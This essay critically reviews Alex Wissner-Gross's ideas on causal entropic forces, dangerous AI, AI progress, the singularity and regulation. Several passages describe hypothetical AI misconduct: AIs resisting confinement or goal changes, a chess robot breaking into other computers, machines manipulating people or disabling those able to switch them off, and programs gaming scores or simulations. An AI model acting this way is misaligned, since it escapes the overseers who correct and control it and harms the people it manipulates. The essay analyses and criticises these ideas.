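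The equation doesn't determine whether eight or four is right. The longer horizon lets the theory fit a marriage, but the theory would have fitted a decision to stay single equally well. To test it, a researcher would have to fix the horizon and the list of options before seeing what people chose. Some choices seem hard for the theory to explain however the options are counted, such as a dying man's decision to marry when he has almost no future left to enlarge.

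The same freedom in choosing the setup affects the simulations. Marcus and Davis point out that in the tool puzzle, the large disk had the most options once it could touch the disk that stood for food, so the force drove it there. They add that the theory offers no general way to make a system's goals match its programmer's. They made this point in passing in 2013, but it matters a good deal for what Wissner-Gross said about dangerous AI.

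### Control before intelligence

In *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics* (2013), an article on the website io9, Wissner-Gross proposed that intelligence emerges from the effort to take control of all possible futures. This reverses the usual story about dangerous AI, in which people build a very intelligent machine that then decides to take over the world. "We may have gotten the order of dependence all wrong," he said. He repeated the claim in the TED talk, where he called the urge to control the future "a more fundamental principle than that of intelligence".

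Many AI researchers who worry about machines seeking power start with the machine's goal instead. On his site Self-Aware Systems, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro gives the example of a machine whose goal is to play good chess. It should try to get more resources if they would help it play better. Elsewhere on the site, he describes a robot that would break into other computers to run its chess programs on them. The robot would seek control only as a means to playing chess.

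Go fits Omohundro's account better, because the programs Wissner-Gross cites counted wins rather than options. In his talk he again said that these programs try to maximise future options, but he had told io9 that the best move is the one that preserves "the greatest fraction of possible wins".

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, discusses causal entropic forces alongside a program that he wrote in 1980 for the board game Othello. It scored each position by adding up several features, and learned from experience how much weight each one deserved. It improved greatly when he added one feature:

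mobility = (moves open to the program) − (moves open to its opponent)

After that nobody in his university department could beat it, and its opponents often had only one or two legal moves. Hibbard expects that any agent competing with others will restrict their options if this helps it reach its goals. He imagines a company's AI that talks to everyone through personal devices. It could avoid mentioning choices it did not want people to make, or get their friends to pressure them.

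Hibbard's formula subtracts the opponent's available moves from the program's, while the letter's equation has no such subtraction. Suppose one move in Othello leaves the opponent 7 replies, each followed by 8 possible moves for the program, and another leaves 1 reply followed by 6 possible moves. Hibbard's feature scores the first at 8 − 7 = 1 and the second at 6 − 1 = 5, so it favours the move that restricts the opponent. The causal path entropy counts the futures of the whole system, including the opponent's. The first move allows 7 × 8 = 56 continuations and the second only 6, so if all of them are equally likely, a causal entropic player would choose the move that leaves its opponent more replies.

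A push towards varied futures therefore differs from a drive for control, because other people acting freely make the future more varied. A machine that followed the letter's equation would have some reason to let them. Wissner-Gross's warning makes more sense for a machine that counts only its own options. One of the LessWrong readers thought "power" was a better word than "entropy" for what the theory describes. It suits Hibbard's program, and perhaps the talk, better than it suits the letter.

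Whether control is a means to a goal or what intelligence consists of also affects what designers could do about the danger. If it is a means to a goal, they can try to change the goal. Hibbard argues that an AI will spy, lie and manipulate only if this raises its utility, the score by which it ranks outcomes, so a score that reflects human values would remove the motive. That is very hard to do, but possible in principle. If intelligence consists of grabbing control, removing the urge would also remove the intelligence. Wissner-Gross told io9 that AIs "may be fundamentally antithetical to being boxed", meaning confined so that they cannot act on the outside world. He also suggested defining general intelligence as the result of a process that tries to avoid confinement.

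His example was an early version of the balancing simulation, with an agent on a pogo stick. Entropica could "break" the simulation by pushing up and down in a particular rhythm, and he compared this to an AI trying to escape. A more ordinary explanation is that the simulated physics had a fault, which let the program find high-scoring movements that its programmers had not intended to allow. It needed no idea of a box or of a world outside to do this. That is only partly reassuring, because a more capable program might also escape real confinement without any such idea.

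Wissner-Gross also suggested to io9 that an AI which kept rewriting itself might end up maximising causal entropy, whatever it had started out maximising. He called this a possible "fixed point", a state that further rewriting would leave unchanged. Omohundro, by contrast, expects his chess machine to resist any change to its goal, because a machine with a different goal would play less chess. An experiment could distinguish the two predictions, but Wissner-Gross gave no derivation of his, and the letter does not cover programs that rewrite themselves.

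### *Engines of Freedom*

When io9 asked whether such machines would be friendly, Wissner-Gross replied that "we don't yet have a universal answer". He was more hopeful two years later in *Engines Of Freedom* (2015), written for the website Edge. He predicted that intelligent machines would think about how to make themselves freer, as intelligent people do. A robot holding a tool, for example, would realise that the tool let it reach futures it otherwise couldn't.

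He expects these machines to have "great empathy for humans", because understanding people's feelings would help with any goal that needs their cooperation. But a machine could also use that understanding to manipulate people, as a confidence trickster does. He also argues that destructive acts would be unintelligent, since they are hard to reverse and so reduce future freedom. Such acts reduce the victim's freedom, but whether they reduce the machine's depends on who the victim is. A machine might gain a good deal of freedom by permanently disabling a rival, or the people able to switch it off.

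He gives a different reason for the most selfish machines to treat people well, which is that doing so could raise the probability that they live in a universe where still higher intelligences treat them well. He compares this to the reasoning of people who support animal rights, though most of them care more about animals' suffering than about how some superior being might treat humans. The argument depends on a link between the machine's behavior and that of the higher intelligences, and he doesn't supply one.

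As a precaution, he suggests building machines that maximise humanity's future freedom instead of their own. He expects this to reproduce Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people and require them to obey. He does not explain how to add up the freedom of billions of people who want incompatible things. The example of marriage is also a problem here, because a machine that guarded people's options too carefully might try to stop them from making promises.

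The essay is most concrete about financial trading, which he knew from his work with Freer. He regards wealth as "arguably just a measure of freedom", so he expects freedom-seeking machines to be drawn to markets, and he treats trading programs as a preview. He thinks the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock exchanges in a crisis may lead to central powers to cut AIs off from the outside world, and that the rules requiring large traders to report their positions may lead to compulsory licences for advanced AIs.

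This preview does not support his prediction of empathy. Trading programs already deal mostly with one another in what he calls a "sub-500-ms economy", which is too fast for people to take part in, and he had told io9 that the programs seemed to have become somewhat apathetic to the human economy. The cut-off power also fits poorly with his theory. An exchange can stop a trading program because the program has to trade through the exchange, but a more general AI might have other ways to act, and by his own account in 2013 it would resist confinement. He does not return to that problem in the essay.

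Wissner-Gross proposes a progressive "intelligence tax" to address a growing gap between people and machines. He reasons that if intelligence is an engine for gaining freedom, and wealth measures freedom, a government could tax intelligence much as it taxes wealth. It would first need a way to measure how intelligent a machine is, and he doesn't propose one. In the longer run, he thinks people may have an incentive to merge with their machines, once even the most important economic decisions happen faster than a human can react.

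## His writing on AI progress: datasets, acceleration and the singularity

### Datasets and algorithms

In *Datasets Over Algorithms*, published by Edge in 2016, Wissner-Gross asked why computer vision had taken nearly half a century when two founders of the field had expected to solve it in a summer. He suggested that researchers had the algorithms they needed long before they had good enough training data. As evidence, he listed six well-known advances and the ages of the algorithm and dataset behind each.

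| Advance | Algorithm | Dataset | Years since algorithm | Years since dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition of spontaneous speech, 1994 | Hidden Markov model, 1984 | Spoken *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts, 1991 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess, 1997 | NegaScout, 1983 | 700,000 grandmaster games, 1991 | 14 | 6 |
| Google translates Arabic and Chinese, 2005 | Statistical translation, 1988 | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
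| Watson wins *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts, 1991 | 8.6 million documents, 2010 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet classifies objects, 2014 | Convolutional neural network, 1989 | ImageNet, 1.5 million labelled images, 2010 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays 29 Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning, 1992 | Over 50 Atari games, 2013 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | | | 18.2 | 2.7 |

Wissner-Gross says that advances follow datasets about six times faster than they follow algorithms, which is a fair approximation of the unrounded ratio, 6.8. His reasoning is also sensible, though limited. If an algorithm has been available for eighteen years and an advance comes soon after a suitable dataset appears, the dataset was probably what was missing.

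But the result depends heavily on how he chose the dates. He dates each algorithm from its first publication, even where the winning program used a much later variant. GoogLeNet's network design was new in 2014, and DeepMind first described its variant of Q-learning in 2013. He dates Watson's documents from their last update, in 2010, although Wikipedia, one of the sources, opened in 2001. Using these three dates instead gives averages of 10.5 years for algorithms and 4.2 for datasets, and lowers the ratio to 2.5.

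Two later breakthroughs have the same problem. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won the main contest for predicting protein shapes. It relied on attention, the technique behind a 2017 network design called the transformer, and was trained on the Protein Data Bank, which opened in 1971. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, also from 2020, was a transformer trained largely on Common Crawl, an archive of web pages begun in 2008. In both cases the algorithm was three years old and the dataset much older, which reverses the pattern in the essay. Dating the datasets by their last update, as Wissner-Gross did for Watson, would make them newer than the algorithms again, because both companies used recent versions.

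He also leaves out computing power. IBM rebuilt Deep Blue with faster chips between its defeat by Kasparov in 1996 and its victory in 1997. When it won, the hardware was about a year old and the dataset was six years old, so by his own method the chips are a better candidate than the data for what had been missing. All six of his cases are also successes, and without the many large datasets that never led to a famous result, nobody can tell how often new data is enough.

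Based on his hypothesis, Wissner-Gross thought that existing algorithms and hardware might, within a few years, write long compositions as well as people do, pass standard exams and converse well enough to be mistaken for a person, if someone trained them on the right data. He was right about the exams, many of which GPT-4 passed in 2023. But GPT-4 is a transformer, a basic design that did not exist when he wrote, and OpenAI trained it with far more computing power than anyone had used on a model in 2016.

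Recent research also suggests that algorithms contribute more to AI progress than he thought. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so that after two years a developer can reach the same result with a thirty-sixth of the computation. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, though he called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Improvement on this scale would be surprising if the key algorithms had been published before 2016. But some of it may be due to better training data, which also lets a developer reach a given score with less computation. Estimates inferred from scores and computation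 can therefore count better data as better algorithms.

### The Innermost Loop and *Moonshots*

Wissner-Gross now writes about AI mainly in The Innermost Loop, a daily newsletter that he says reaches more than 100,000 readers. Its constant theme is the Singularity, a period in which AI drives technological change faster than people can follow. He uses the word for the present, while most people who use it mean something in the future. "The Singularity is the weather now, not the forecast," he wrote in the newsletter's *Welcome to April 27, 2026* (2026).

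A typical issue fits dozens of news items about models, chips, power stations, robots, rockets and medicine into a few paragraphs. His own opinions appear mostly in the first and last lines and in short asides, and they are usually bolder than the news. In The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to August 10, 2026* (2026), he wrote that the Singularity was "now the internet's majority user", referring to news that automated traffic had overtaken human traffic in May. That is a real change, but automated traffic also includes simple programs that copy web pages.

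In The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to February 16, 2026* (2026), he reported that the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon surpasses people, had judged progress in 2025 to be nearly 65% as fast as they predicted. He also reported that this pace implied full automation of software engineering in late 2027 or early 2028, but he did not mention that progress had been slower than forecast. The same issue covers claims about aliens in much the same tone as the AI news.

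He is also a regular co-host of *Moonshots*, a podcast run by Peter Diamandis, who founded the XPRIZE competitions. The other regulars are Salim Ismail, who writes about fast-growing organisations, and the entrepreneur Dave Blundin. According to *Moonshots EP 201* (2025), the company RDCO's notes on an October 2025 episode, all four hosts agreed that they were already living in the singularity. Wissner-Gross said that, seen from 1900, it would look like a vertical line on a graph, but that everything feels smooth from inside.

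This is a good description of ordinary exponential growth. Something that doubles every year grows 1,024-fold in ten years, whichever year the count starts from, so the growth ahead always looks like a wall even though people living through it see the same steady doubling. A curve with a mathematical singularity, such as 1/(T − t), instead goes to infinity as the time t approaches a definite date T. Wissner-Gross doesn't claim that any such date exists. In a February 2026 episode, transcribed in StationLM's *The AI CEO Arrives* (2026), he called the singularity "an interval over time" and said that people were getting closer to its centre. An exponential curve has no centre, and although an S-shaped curve has one at its steepest point, its growth then slows, which he doesn't seem to expect. In the same episode he also enjoyed the suggestion, from Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, that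 the singularity happened in the late 1960s, when one computer sent another the first network packet. With a definition this loose, it is hard to see what could show that the singularity has not begun.

Wissner-Gross gave two reasons why OpenAI had cut the time between its model releases from 97 days to 29. The first was competition, which he called the boring explanation. The second was a change in how companies make models. At first, they trained each new model from scratch on a larger collection of text. Then, with reasoning models, they could use one model to generate training data for the next. Now, he said, models were starting to write their successors' code. On this account, the previous model increasingly supplies both the data and the algorithms, so it matters less which of the two used to hold progress back.

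Wissner-Gross thinks human labour both competes with AI and complements it, so he expects people who still have jobs to work harder than ever for the next few years. He joked that "996", the Chinese schedule of working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, would become "997". He also expects AI to replace chief executives before electricians, because many intellectual tasks are easier for machines than unskilled manual work is. He thought it "very likely" that an AI was already running a company with a billion dollars in annual revenue behind a human figurehead, but he didn't name one.

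### *Solve Everything*

His fullest statement about the future is *Solve Everything: Achieving Abundance by 2035*, a 92-page blueprint that he and Diamandis published in February 2026. Diamandis credits him as first author and with most of the ideas. The blueprint's central claim is that AI is making expert thinking so cheap that the main question is which problems to apply it to.

Wissner-Gross has often said that AI will "solve" mathematics or physics, and on the podcast he explained that a field is solved when adding computing power reliably produces more answers. This requires a clear purpose, a list of tasks, data, capable models, some way for the models to act, and checks on the results. Most of all, it requires what the two men call a targeting system, a benchmark that measures progress so well that people can pay for results. For example, a health service that counts patients seen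 per hour will get short appointments, but it may get better medicine if it counts patients who are still healthy five years later.

In his later writing, benchmarks play the role that datasets played in his 2016 essay. In both, he argues that good problem statements are scarce and that progress follows once someone supplies one.

In the announcement, The Innermost Loop's *Solve Everything*, his timetable calls for mathematics, code and physics to be solved in 2026 and 2027. Chemistry, materials and biology follow from 2028 to 2031, with the help of a "Virtual Cell", and energy, climate, food and infrastructure from 2032 to 2035. The fifteen goals include growing organs on demand, ending hunger, commercial fusion, uploading a human mind and doubling the healthy human lifespan. He says that society has about 18 months, or until roughly August 2027, to set rules and standards that will last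 for decades, as the QWERTY keyboard has.

Ismail raised the best objections when the authors presented the work on *Moonshots*. He argued that scarcity today comes less from a lack of ability than from regulation, incentives and established power. He also objected to the "Maturation Curve", a scale on which every field moves from confusion to being solved. He said that industries get stuck, citing self-driving cars, and that the curve therefore describes the past better than it predicts the future. Wissner-Gross conceded that "it's only a model", but held that one field after another was giving way to automated intelligence. On scarcity, he suggested that producing more might be easier than redistributing what already exists.

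His main precedent is AlphaFold. Finding the structure of a single protein could once take a doctoral student five years or more, and then AlphaFold predicted millions. He credits AlphaFold 3, but AlphaFold 2 had already done this. It is a strong example, but it also shows why other fields may be slower. Protein researchers had run a prediction contest since 1994 and had decades of laboratory results for training programs. Nobody has anything comparable for hunger, which depends on wars, wages and roads as well as on growing food. Even with a predicted structure, a drug company still has to run trials to find out whether its drug works.

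In Daily Friend's *The giddy side of AI* (2026), the columnist Steven Boykey Sidley says he first thought "what fools", but then decided that there was enough gloom about AI already and that the optimists deserved a hearing. He mentions critics who accuse the abundance movement of magical thinking, but doesn't repeat their arguments. In his view, none of the goals is unrealistic in principle, and only their timing and fair distribution are debatable. Timing is a serious problem for at least one of them. If researchers began a treatment in 2030, they could not know by 2035 that it had doubled anyone's healthy life, because they would have to follow people for decades. Faster thinking wouldn't shorten that wait, although better early signs of ageing might let researchers make a good guess.

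### Forecasts and measurements

According to RDCO (2025), Wissner-Gross predicted in December 2025 that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, and he named the Navier-Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis as the candidates. The Clay Mathematics Institute set the seven Millennium problems in 2000, with a prize of $1 million for each, and mathematicians had solved only one by the time of his prediction.

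Both of the problems that Wissner-Gross named were solved within the year. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a group of 10,000 AI agents had settled the Navier-Stokes problem. The agents showed that the equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up", or form a mathematical singularity (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). In November, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026).

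Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had similarly said in January 2025 that his company might solve one of the Millennium problems within a year and a half. But a small play-money market, *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?*, gave one team linked to DeepMind only a 22% chance. The market covered only one team and one problem, so the chance that any AI would solve either problem was higher. Even so, Wissner-Gross's prediction was bold and had a deadline, and it came true.

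The best general evidence for his outlook comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled human if the model completes such tasks half the time. In The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to February 23, 2026* (2026), he relayed METR's estimate of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour for the best models in March 2025. It found the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

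This is very fast growth, and it fits his claim that AI will advance first in fields with checkable answers, since METR's tasks are mostly software tasks that a computer can check. It is much weaker evidence for the later stages of his timetable, where the work involves patients, power grids and farmland. Failing half the time also matters more in a hospital than in a programming test.

His economic forecast has less support. In The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to 2026* (2026), he relayed Yale economists' estimate that AI could raise US productivity by 20% over the next decade, and said this was likely a "wild underestimate". A 20% gain over ten years is about 1.8% a year. Six weeks later he reported that US productivity had grown by 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average for the previous decade, which implies an earlier average of about 1.4%. So even if AI caused the whole improvement, it added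 about 1.3 percentage points, less than the Yale estimate requires. Growth could still speed up considerably later in the decade.

### Safety, regulation and the status of machines

He ended the same New Year issue with the words "the biggest risk is stopping". He gave no argument of his own for this. The line immediately follows a one-sentence report that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, now argues that technological growth minimises existential risk (the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently ruins its future).

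One argument for that view is that faster progress gets humanity through a dangerous period sooner. If such a period lasts ten years, with a 1% chance of disaster each year, the total risk is about 10%. Getting through it in five years would cut the risk to about 5%. But if the hurry leaves less time for testing and raises the yearly risk to 3%, the total over five years becomes about 14%. Whether going faster reduces the total risk therefore depends on how much it raises the yearly risk, and the slogan includes no estimate of that.

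When the *Moonshots* hosts discussed a safety researcher's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026, Wissner-Gross first suggested that it had become fashionable for executives with plenty of vested stock to leave "in a cloud of moral purity". He then said that worry about existential risk was reasonable as AI grew more capable, and that this was the time "to run into the fire", because people working on AI now had the most influence over how it turned out.

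He has suggested technical answers to alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, but only in outline. In the 2016 essay, he thought friendly datasets might be simpler to make than friendly algorithms. Ten years later, he proposed benchmarks as the way to check whether self-improving systems are heading in a good direction. Benchmarks would help people notice some problems, but a system that optimises a score may find a way to raise it without doing the job, much as the pogo-stick program in his 2013 example exploited its simulation.

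*Solve Everything* includes chapters and checklists on safety, but its opening story about 2026 mocks an "old guard" that still holds press conferences about "AI safety guidelines". In the worst of its three futures, the "Dark Path", a safety incident freezes progress. In his summary, Wissner-Gross mentions the freeze but not the people the incident might harm.

He is generally hostile to regulation that slows construction. When legislators in New York proposed to halt new data centres, he said the state was subsidising a move into orbit, and called this "perversely quite exciting". By July 2026 he had reported that New York was the first state to stop large data centres for a year. A pause in one state doesn't establish that orbit is the cheaper alternative, and a company could more easily build in another state. His position has shifted since 2015, when he expected compulsory licences for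 advanced AIs and didn't seem to mind.

Wissner-Gross stated his opposition to a pause most clearly in The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 14, 2026*. After hundreds of people marched on OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind with signs reading "Pause AI", he wrote that "the revolution will not be paused". Two weeks later, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), which asked the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. He did not mention the letter in his issue of 10 August.

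Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. It is unclear from Wissner-Gross's slogans whether he would accept such a wait. On the podcast he had already complained that AI companies risk putting too much of their computing power into building better AI researchers and too little into other problems. Someone who believes that could support some limits on self-improvement, but he has not said what they would be.

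He has not clearly said whether he thinks present AI systems are conscious or deserve rights, though he likes to talk as if they might be. On *Moonshots* he read out an e-mail from an AI agent that claimed to be debating "correction rights" with other models, and described the debate as a small singularity summit. He has also spoken of "future forms of personhood". In February he wrote that "de-facto personhood is shipping faster than courts can review it", but the two stories that followed were about animals rather than AI (elephants in a Pittsburgh zoo and a wild turkey in Manhattan).

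Wissner-Gross has a financial interest in much of what he writes about. He has backed or advised more than 40 technology companies and is the founder and chief scientist of Physical Superintelligence, which would benefit if investors believed that AI is about to solve physics. He disclosed his stake in that company on *Moonshots* when he explained what solving a field means. His newsletter covers chips, energy, robotics and space as well as AI, so to judge his enthusiasm, readers would need to know which companies in those industries he has backed.
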